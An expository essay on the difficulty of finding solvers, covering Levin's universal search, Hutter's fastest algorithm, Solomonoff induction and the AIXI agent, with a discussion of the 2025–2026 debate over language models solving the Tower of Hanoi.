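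Unlimited practice would make the measure almost useless, because one short policy would be acceptable for nearly every task. That policy would try all programs for as many trials as necessary, then keep using the best. Hernández-Orallo avoids this by fixing the number of trials and counting the steps spent searching during them. A task's difficulty therefore depends partly on how many trials are allowed.

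Sorting a list shows how the difficulty of finding a solver differs from problem complexity. The best methods that work by comparing items take on the order of n log n comparisons for n items, but this doesn't measure how hard it is to come up with a sorting program. A program that repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order is very short but takes about n² steps, which is acceptable for short lists. If the lists are long and the time limit is strict, the searcher has to find a cleverer and usually longer program, which is harder.

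### Why one instance has no difficulty of its own

Hernández-Orallo concludes that an instance is difficult only relative to a task with many other instances. Most people would say that 1252/626 is harder than 6/3, but if either were the only instance in a task, the best policy would be "output 2". As with stored tables, a solver can memorise any single answer.

Counting the steps that a division algorithm takes is also not enough, because the count depends on the algorithm's shortcuts and so measures the algorithm rather than the instance. For example, one algorithm might take more steps on 13528/13528 than on 1252/626, but 13528/13528 is easy for anyone who uses the shortcut "a number divided by itself is 1".

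Hernández-Orallo proposes starting with a very high tolerance for the whole task and gradually lowering it, finding the best policy at each level. An instance is as difficult as the easiest of these policies that gets it right. In a test where people continue a series of letters, a crude policy that knows a few common patterns can continue "aaaaaaa", but "aacaeag" needs a better one. Instances that don't fit the general pattern of a task count as hard.

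Oddly, if "always choose left" is the best policy at high tolerance, the definition makes every instance where the left panel has fewer dots trivially easy, even one with 15 dots on the left and 16 on the right. Hernández-Orallo doesn't claim that the definition gives intuitive values for every task.

### A short program with a long output

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

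A solver can move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, and then moving the n − 1 disks on top of it. The same procedure works for the n − 1 disks, and so on down to one. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. No method takes fewer moves, because the largest disk can't move to its destination until all the others are on the spare peg.

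A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines, whatever the number of disks, so even a list of a million moves has very low Kolmogorov complexity. The running time is exponential only because the list is so long, and each move is easy to work out. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk.

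Each extra disk doubles S, so it adds only about one unit of difficulty on Hernández-Orallo's second measure. Going from 8 disks to 15 multiplies the number of moves by 128 but adds only about seven units.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
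| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | practically zero |

Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 this puzzle became central to a debate about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested such models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move without using other software, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

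Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks. At around eight disks, the reasoning models' success rates fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more intermediate steps at first but fewer near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

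*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. These models clearly had the short program, and they probably didn't have to discover it because the puzzle is so well known. For the Tower of Hanoi, then, the Apple experiment mainly measured how reliably the models could carry out a long procedure.

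Lawsen's other argument, that the models ran out of room or stopped early to save space, explains much less. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, well above the number at which the models failed. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50 out of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

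Could the failures come from small errors that add up? If every move carried the same independent risk, a first mistake around move 50 would imply an error rate of about 2 percent. Nearly half of all five-disk solutions would then contain an error, which doesn't fit Claude's near-perfect score. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the errors are correlated. In their model, small inaccuracies accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

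accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. As an illustration, suppose that r is such that a model solves five disks 98 percent of the time. The formula then gives about 62 percent for six disks, 21 percent for seven and 6 percent for eight. A smooth decline in the number of moves looks like a collapse when each disk doubles that number.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for choosing each disk and asked for the first c moves with ten disks. Accuracy fell as the formula predicts. The good fit doesn't prove that attention caused the decline, but it shows that one needn't assume a breakdown in reasoning to explain it. It also weakens one of Apple's replies, that models still failed when the researchers removed the randomness from token selection, because errors inside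 the network would remain.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula fitted. This partly supports Apple's criticism that models are inconsistent.

If the trouble is unreliable execution, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the more than one million moves for 20 disks without a mistake. The system asks for each move separately and repeats the request until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each answer has an independent 8 percent chance of being wrong and the winner needs an eight-vote lead, the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.3 percent.

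Voting works less well when a model keeps getting the same step wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the model o4-mini was wrong at most 8 percent of the time on any step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces, it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps, even with the best strategy in the prompt. Taking more votes on those steps only confirms the mistake. Having the model work out several moves ahead helped, because later contradictions can expose an early error. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty came largely from the solver rather than the puzzle.

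Apple's other puzzles are better evidence about planning. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the original tests included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases but noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They suggest that few such puzzles appeared in the models' training data. If so, the models had to find a method themselves, whereas they already had one for the Tower of Hanoi.

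The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty here too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

Puzzle results also distinguish planning from long execution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. But GPT-5 Pro was one of the two best models on River Crossing and the best on satisfiability, where there is no short procedure to follow.

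In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy falls abruptly as disks are added, even for a solver that follows the right algorithm throughout. If each step succeeds with probability p, a solution of L steps succeeds with probability pᴸ. This formula comes from Utsho and colleagues, and it undermines their reading of an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching.

Not all models reduce their effort on longer problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of Apple's puzzles. The number of tokens it uses for intermediate steps grows in proportion to the length of the plan, and in those steps it lists the blocks it must remove to reach each block it needs.

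## Universal search: one program nearly as fast as any other

Suppose a programmer has two programs that look for a winning line in a game. One explores every line a little way, and the other follows each line to its end. The programmer can't tell which will be faster, but can run both at once, give each half of the computer's time, and stop when either finds the answer. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, points out that this takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

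In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, a young mathematician in Moscow, realised that the same trick works with all possible programs at once. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract, and preferred Levin's discovery that every search problem can be translated into one about tiling. Levin was in trouble with the communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish quickly while he still could. Both results appeared in one very short paper in 1973.

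### Giving every program a share

Levin's method needs a problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is an example, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. In general, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given a value x and a function g that is quick to compute.

*Universal search*, or Levin search, runs every program on x at the same time. A program of L bits gets a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share. Whenever a program outputs some y, the search computes g(y) and stops if it equals x.

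The shares must add up to at most 1, and they do if no program is the beginning of another. To see why, imagine tossing a coin repeatedly and writing down the results as bits. The chance that the bits start with a particular program of L bits is 1/2ᴸ. The bits can start with at most one program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

Now suppose that some program of L bits would solve x in t steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 2ᴸ, so the search takes at most about

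2ᴸ × t

steps. It may take fewer, because another program may finish first. The bound holds for every program that solves x, so nobody needs to know which program is best, or even to have written it. Most programs output nonsense or run forever. The check catches the nonsense, and a program that never stops can only use up its own share.

An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, but it can alternate between them. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in rounds with budgets of 2 steps, 4, 8, and so on. Each round restarts every program short enough to get at least one step and runs it for its share of the budget. If the last round has a budget of T steps, all the earlier rounds together take fewer than T steps, so the total is below 2T. Chedid credits Ray Solomonoff with the resulting bound of 2ᴸ⁺¹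 × t. This bound assumes that the last budget is exactly what the program needs. Because the budgets double, the last one can be almost twice as large as necessary, which can increase the bound by up to another factor of 2.

An even simpler schedule ignores length. It numbers all programs and gives them single steps in the order

1213121412131215…

Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Program 3 therefore runs at step 4 and at every eighth step after that. If it needs 100 steps, it finishes at step 796, so the schedule makes it about 8 times slower. In general, the schedule makes program k about 2ᵏ times slower.

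This looks far worse than weighting by length. In a list of all bit strings ordered by length, a 20-bit program is more than a million places down. The simple schedule would slow it by a factor of more than 2 to the power of a million, compared with about a million for Levin's shares. However, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, noticed that the two schedules are equally good asymptotically. The length-weighted search is itself a program, so it has some number m on the list, and the simple schedule gives it one step in every 2ᵐ. The simple schedule is therefore never more than about 2ᵐ times slower, whatever the problem. Hutter still recommends the weighted version because 2ᵐ is large. Both are optimal by the usual definition, which is coarse enough to ignore a factor of 2ᵐ.

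### Two to the power of the program's length

The factor 2ᴸ doesn't depend on the input, so it doesn't affect the growth rate, but it is enormous for all but the tiniest programs. The table assumes a solver that takes a millionth of a second, including the time to check its answer.

| Length of the solver | Characters of text | Slowdown | Time for universal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 or 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
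| 80 bits | 10 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |
| 100 bits | 12 or 13 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1,000 bits | 125 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years |

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, writes that the search may already be extremely slow for a program of ten bytes, or 80 bits. Even Karatsuba's method, at a dozen or so lines of code, takes well over 1,000 bits.

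The logarithm of Levin's bound is L + log₂ t, Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty. Levin applies it to single instances, taking the smallest value among all programs that produce the answer. One can then ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than of theorems in general. Unlike instance complexity, this measure includes computing time. A short proof can be harder to find than a long one if it takes more computing to produce.

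Some of the programs that universal search runs simply print a fixed text. For a satisfiability problem with 50 yes-or-no variables, a program that prints the 50 correct settings needs little more than 50 bits, whereas a good general solver needs thousands. Universal search will therefore reach the printing program first. It can reach the general solver first only when the answers are about as long as the solver, and by then the search takes 2 to the power of several thousand steps. So on any instance it could finish in practice, universal search mostly guesses answers, helped by whatever very short programs happen to work.

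Trevisan showed that if a cleverer schedule could make the slowdown grow only polynomially with the length of the program, P would equal NP. For any satisfiable formula, there is a program that stores the formula and a solution to it. This program is about as long as the formula and answers almost at once. A search with only a polynomial slowdown would take at most polynomially longer, even without being given the program, so it would solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. The argument doesn't rule out a slowdown between polynomial and exponential.

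Levin doubts that the constants must be enormous, partly because people prove theorems with brains that evolved for other things. He asks whether there is an algorithm for a problem such as three-colouring (assigning one of three colours to each point of a network so that no two linked points match) that no other algorithm can outperform by a factor of ten on infinitely many instances. The question is open. Such an algorithm would need a very concise programming language, since each wasted bit doubles the search time.

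### Searching through proofs

Universal search does not help when there is no quick way to check an answer. It also runs forever when no answer exists, as with a formula that has no solution, because no output passes the check.

Hutter's algorithm relies on proofs about programs, so it doesn't need to check their outputs. It starts from p\*, which is a program that solves the problem, possibly very slowly, or a formal specification of what to compute. It also needs a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check proofs. Given an input x, it runs three processes side by side:

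- Process A gets 10 percent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and looks for those showing that some program p always gives the same output as p\*, and takes at most t(x) steps on every input x. It adds each such program and its time bound to a list.
- Process B gets another 10 percent. It calculates the listed time bounds for the current input, all in parallel, with larger shares for shorter programs and bounds. When a bound turns out lower than the lowest so far, the program that goes with it becomes the favourite.
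- Process C gets the remaining 80 percent. It runs the favourite for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting again with whichever program is the favourite at that moment. When a program finishes, process C prints the result and everything stops. At the beginning the favourite is p\* itself.

Process C runs only p\* and programs that provably give the same output, so its answer needs no further check.

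Hutter's theorem concerns any program p whose correctness and time bound t_p(x) have a proof in the chosen system. It states that the whole algorithm takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on the input.

The factor of 5 comes from process C's restarts. Suppose process B has already calculated p's bound of t steps. Process C then needs a run of at least t steps. Because each run is twice as long as the last, the first sufficient run is at most 2t steps long, and that run and all the earlier ones total less than 4t steps. Process C gets 80 percent of the time, so the overall time is less than 4t divided by 0.8, or 5t. Giving process C a larger share lowers the factor to just above 4, the lowest Hutter could reach in this paper. *The New AI* gives the factor for Hutter's method as just above 1.

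The factor is small because Hutter's algorithm spends hardly any time running slow candidates, whereas Levin's search keeps giving every program a share of the running time until the end. In Hutter's algorithm, processes A and B only read proofs and calculate time bounds. A bound is usually a simple formula such as 2n³, which takes almost no time to calculate even if the program itself would run for years.

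The exponential cost is still there, in the constants. If the shortest suitable proof has m bits, process A may have to go through nearly 2ᵐ⁺¹ proofs before it has dealt with that one, and checking each takes on the order of m² steps. Process A has only a tenth of the time, and process C's doubling can multiply the delay by 4. This gives

c_p = 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ × (on the order of m²).

Each extra bit in the proof doubles the delay, so each extra character multiplies it by about 256. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the delay is around 10³⁰⁹ steps, assuming the last term is exactly m². A formal proof that a useful algorithm is correct would be far longer. The other constant, d_p, is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time bound.

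Process A doesn't depend on the input, so a computer could keep the list and perform the c_p steps only once, however many inputs follow. But even once, 10³⁰⁹ steps are too many to carry out.

Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would lower the constants. More speculatively, he thought that proof formats a computer can check by reading only a small part of each proof might reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. Trevisan's argument makes that very unlikely in general, because the programs with one stored solution also have short proofs of correctness, so constants that small would again make P equal to NP. Better provers may still help with particular problems, since a good prover need not try every shorter proof first.

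### The matrix multiplication example

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The textbook method takes n²(2n − 1) operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about c × n^2.81, for some constant c. Given the textbook method as p\*, Hutter's algorithm takes at most 5c × n^2.81 steps, plus a constant and a small term for calculating the bound. It doesn't help anyone who already knows Strassen's method, because running that method directly is faster.

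The guarantee also covers methods that nobody has discovered. Hutter's example was an imaginary method for multiplying matrices in d × n² log n steps. If the method and the required proofs existed, Hutter's algorithm would multiply matrices in at most 5d × n² log n steps plus a constant.

A real case arose in 2026, when OpenAI lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25. More than three decades of earlier work had only lowered it from 2.3755 to 2.371177, according to Li (2026) in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. OpenAI's original proof didn't construct the algorithms, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave explicit ones for integer matrices, with exponents as close to 2.25 as one likes. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, proved the same bound for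 every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, including the system with only 0 and 1, which Hutter had suggested using to avoid complications with large numbers.

Given enough time, process A would find these algorithms and their proofs. So the program that Hutter published in 2002 already had an exponent of at most 2.25, though nobody knew this for 24 years. Coppersmith and Winograd's limit on single algorithms of the usual kind doesn't apply to this program, because it can switch to better methods as the matrices grow. For n × n matrices, its running time eventually grows more slowly than n raised to any exponent above 2.25.

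OpenAI's lower bound rules out Hutter's hypothetical n² log n method, at least for ordinary arithmetic. Kasanmascheff describes the bound as applying to methods that treat the entries as unknowns, so it doesn't directly cover a program that inspects their individual bits.

None of this helps multiply matrices in practice. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and Hutter's algorithm adds more. A delay of 10³⁰⁹ steps is longer than the textbook calculation for any matrix with fewer than about 10¹⁰³ rows. For any matrix that fits in a computer, process A would find nothing in time, so process C would run the textbook method it started with, a few times more slowly than usual.

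Hutter also chose this example because it doesn't suit Levin's search. The obvious way to check a proposed product C of two matrices A and B is to multiply A and B and compare the result with C, but a searcher who can do that quickly has no need to search. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, proved that any check that uses exact arithmetic, makes no random choices and is always right has the same exponent as multiplication.

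A check that may occasionally be wrong can be much faster. To check whether AB = C, Rūsiņš Freivalds's method picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. This takes about n² steps. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a non-zero entry. Flipping the bit of r that this entry multiplies changes the result for that row, so at most half of all possible columns fail to reveal the error.

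Universal search would use this check on a vast number of wrong outputs, and some might pass by luck. Repeating the check L + 20 times for the output of an L-bit program makes this unlikely. A wrong output then passes with probability at most 1/2ᴸ⁺²⁰. Since the fractions 1/2ᴸ add up to at most 1 over all programs, the risk of ever accepting a wrong product is below one in a million. So Levin's search works for matrix multiplication if one accepts a tiny risk of error, though it is still slowed by its enormous factor.

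### Which rivals count

Levin's theorem requires only that answers can be checked quickly. It compares universal search with every program that finds an answer, including programs that nobody could prove correct and programs that work on only a few instances. If P equals NP, universal search already solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, even if nobody ever proves that P equals NP.

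Hutter's theorem applies to more problems but to fewer rival programs. The problem must be precisely specified, because otherwise there would be nothing to prove. Hutter says the theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems, and writing a good translation would be one. The rival program must have a proof, in the chosen system, that it is correct on every input and keeps to its time bound. The bound must also be quick to calculate. For some methods, such as certain exact programs for the shortest delivery round, nobody knows a good bound that is. The program's actual running time can serve instead, but calculating it means running the program, so the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d_p, which is again exponential in the program's length.

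Hutter considers the demand for proofs mild for well-specified problems, because people who invent algorithms usually prove that they work. This demand also keeps his theorem consistent with Blum's, which says that some problems have no fastest program. Suppose Hutter's algorithm solves Blum's problem in T steps. By Blum's theorem, another program needs at most log₂T steps on nearly all inputs. If that program had a proof of correctness and a tight, easily calculated time bound, Hutter's algorithm would need only about 5 log₂T steps on large inputs, which contradicts the assumption that it takes T. So the faster program has no such proof. It depends on a table of the programs that Blum crosses off, and the table can be complete even if its completeness can't be proved from the axioms.

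Hutter's own algorithm doesn't qualify as a rival either, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out. If the axioms contradicted each other, they would prove every program correct, and process C might run a wrong one. A proof that the algorithm always gives the right answer would therefore show that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

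Hutter's algorithm consists of p\* and a fixed amount of code for the three processes, so if p\* is the shortest program that provably does the job, the whole algorithm is only slightly longer. Its running time is asymptotically within a factor of about 5 of any rival that the theorem covers. By contrast, the faster programs in Blum's theorem need longer and longer tables. Hutter concludes that, among programs with proofs, extra length can save only a fixed number of steps and can't improve the growth rate. That number can be as large as c_p, so in practice a longer program is often well worth having.

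### What "optimal" guarantees

In both theorems, the constant depends on the rival program. The same constant works for every input once the rival is fixed, but no constant works for all rivals. For any given input, a program that stores the answer will be far faster than universal search. There is no input size beyond which either method stays close to the best program for each size.

The theorems are still surprising as statements about what exists. For example, one can write down a factoring algorithm with the best possible growth rate without knowing what that rate is. Oded Goldreich, commenting on Trevisan's paper, observes that people complain about the time needed to run through all programs only after they have understood the proof. Before that, most would have said that Levin's claim was false.

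Hutter claims only this, and describes the paper as a further warning about O( ) notation, in which 10⁴² counts as a constant. He ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thinks Levin's search, matrix multiplication and the new algorithm all suggest that it will, but adds that people might just not have found better algorithms yet.

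Restricted versions of Levin's search run on real computers. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* mentions variants, some with a limited set of programs, that solved small machine-learning problems on which traditional methods had failed. When the set is small, so is the slowdown, but the search is optimal only compared with the programs in the set.

The slowdown also depends on how the search divides its time. *The New AI* writes the factor as 1/P(p), where P(p) is the share of time that program p gets. Levin's 1/2ᴸ is only one choice of shares. If a 1,000-bit solver got a millionth of the time, universal search would be a million times slower than that solver, not 10³⁰¹ times. But the shares can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million programs can have a share that large. Choosing the shares well takes some knowledge of which programs are likely to work, which a solver could get from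 problems it has already solved.

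## General solvers that learn

Universal search and Hutter's fastest algorithm both need an exact statement of the problem before they begin. Someone in a new job has no such statement and has to learn from experience what works. Both algorithms also start from scratch on every problem, whereas people solve new problems faster because of the ones they have already solved. Theorists have mostly worked on these two limitations separately.

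### Predicting a sequence from an unknown source

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, now called *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a solver sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to guess each digit before seeing it. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could be printing the sequence. A program of L bits starts with weight 1/2ᴸ, like its share of time in universal search. These starting weights are the *prior*, the solver's assumptions before it sees any evidence. After each digit, the method drops all programs that printed something else. It then guesses whichever digit has more total weight among the remaining programs that print it next.

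If some program of L bits prints the sequence, this method makes at most L mistakes. The weights initially sum to at most 1. Each mistake means that programs with at least half the remaining weight printed the wrong digit, and discarding them cuts the total by at least half. More than L mistakes would therefore leave a total below 1/2ᴸ. That is impossible, because the program that prints the sequence is never discarded and has a weight of 1/2ᴸ.

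The method also works when the source is partly random, as long as some program can calculate its probabilities. Let K be the length of the shortest such program, and let E be the number of mistakes that someone who knew the true probabilities would expect to make. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the limit on the expected number of extra mistakes as

2K ln 2 + 2√(E × K ln 2).

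Suppose that K is 1,000 bits and that even a fully informed predictor is wrong 10 percent of the time. Over a million digits, that predictor makes 100,000 mistakes, and Solomonoff's method makes at most about 18,000 more. Over a billion digits, the extra mistakes are at most about half a percent of the predictor's total.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without printing another digit. Legg's argument also shows this, because a computable version of the method would get every digit wrong in a sequence built from the opposite of each of its predictions.

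A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how close the approximation is. *The New AI* describes a computable alternative called the Speed Prior, which favours sequences that are quick to compute. Under this prior, the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

### AIXI: from predicting to acting

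A predictor's guesses don't affect the sequence, but an agent's actions affect what happens next. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to this case and called the result AIXI. In each cycle, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle m. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action aₖ that maximises

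Σₑₖ max Σₑₖ₊₁ … max Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q).

Here each "max" is over the agent's next action, and the last sum is over programs q that could be the environment. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future, meaning a series of actions and percepts up to cycle m, AIXI adds up the weights of all programs that would produce both the actual past and that future in response to the agent's actions. It multiplies this total by the reward that the future brings. Then it works backwards from the last cycle, summing over the percepts that might follow each action and choosing the best action at each point. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes a hostile opponent, while AIXI averages over possible environments.

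Suppose an agent has two buttons and has only ever pressed the left one, which gives 1 point each time. For simplicity, suppose only two programs fit this history. In the 20-bit program, the right button gives nothing, and in the 25-bit program, it gives 10 points. The longer program has 1/32 the weight of the shorter one, so its probability is 1/33.

If the agent has one press remaining, the left button gives 1 point and the right button gives about 0.3 points on average, so AIXI presses the left one. If it has 100 presses remaining, always pressing the left button gives 100 points. Trying the right button once and then staying with the better one gives 99 points with probability 32/33 and 1,000 points with probability 1/33, or about 126 on average. AIXI therefore experiments when enough presses remain to benefit from the result, without needing a separate rule.

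Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but also showed that no agent can have a guarantee as strong as Solomonoff's. For example, suppose that in one environment, starting with action 0 brings full reward forever and starting with action 1 brings none, while in another environment the effects are reversed. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may choose the wrong first action and never receive any reward.

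Even when mistakes aren't permanent, acting can be much harder than predicting. If exactly one of a million actions brings a reward, specifying that action takes about 20 bits, so a predictor that is given the right answer after each guess makes only about 20 mistakes. An agent that learns only whether its own attempt succeeded may need nearly a million attempts.

AIXI is incomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. Its definition accounts for how much experience an agent needs, but not how much it has to compute. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher that is secure only if factoring large numbers is slow. AIXI needs hardly any experience to decrypt such a message, because a short program can factor the key and recover the text, even though that program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

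### A version that a computer could run

Hutter also designed a computable agent called AIXItl, where t and l are limits on the running time and length of the programs it considers. Each of these programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the agent does anything, it goes through all proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, as measured by AIXI's prior.
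2. It discards those that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. If a program doesn't finish, its estimate counts as zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The first step prevents a program from gaining control with an inflated estimate. The agent then performs at least as well as any program within the limits that has a suitable proof, if one judges programs by the rewards they can justify.

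The agent runs up to about 2ˡ programs for each action, so each action takes time of order t × 2ˡ. If programs can be up to 100 bits long and each runs for a million steps, this is about 10³⁶ steps per action. Going through the proofs takes far longer, but the agent does this only once.

Hutter lists several weaknesses besides speed. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high estimate, or its estimates may be sound but have no short proof. The agent may also switch programs between cycles, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

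Hutter also sees a similarity between AIXItl and human thinking. People consider several possible reactions, estimate the consequences as well as they can in the time available, and choose the best. Unlike AIXItl, they don't search blindly through every short program or demand a proof of each estimate. He considers AIXItl inferior to human thinking only in computing time, but a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ means nobody could ever run it.

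### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 *no-free-lunch theorems* for search and optimisation seem to rule out general solvers. Under these theorems, all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems of a given type, when each problem has equal weight.

For example, suppose each of 20 doors may have a prize behind it, and all 2²⁰ arrangements are equally likely. Whatever is behind the first 19 doors, the chance of a prize behind the last is one half. So every way of choosing which door to open next finds the same number of prizes on average. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cite such theorems as proof that general-purpose algorithms can't exist.

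The usual reply is that real problems don't come from this uniform distribution. Nearly all long sequences have no pattern, so weighting them equally assumes that the world is noise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption misguided for real situations. If simpler problems have more weight, some algorithms do better on average than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves this for classification, although its fully general algorithms are computable only in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have built-in preferences that suit it.

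Solomonoff's guarantee is consistent with the theorems. It allows up to as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that generates the sequence. A typical random sequence of a million digits has no program much shorter than a million bits, so the guarantee holds for it but is useless.

The reply refutes the claim that no solver can be usefully general, but it assumes that the world has structure which will continue, and no theorem can prove that. We believe it because it has worked so far, which is itself an inductive argument, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges.

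### A prior that an agent can't escape

Jan Leike and Hutter raised a more damaging objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They proved that AIXI can depend completely on the choice of universal machine, or programming language, which determines how long each program is. This choice has little effect on prediction, because if a 100-bit program can translate from one machine to another, switching machines adds at most about 100 mistakes. In 2003 Hutter had written that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the choice.

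Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule that determines what to do after each possible history. The policy can be as bad as "do nothing". They then describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Finally, they construct what they call a *dogmatic* prior, which puts nearly all its weight on this environment.

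As long as the agent follows the policy, everything it sees is equally likely with or without the threat, so it never gets evidence against the threat. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threat has a probability of about 99 percent. Deviating is then worth less than 0.01 on average, even if it would bring the maximum reward in a normal environment. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

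This takes only a small change to the machine. In the example, any program for the original machine needs about 7 extra bits to run on the new one. Solomonoff's method would make at most about 7 more mistakes as a result, but AIXI may never try anything new. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable prior, AIXI gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

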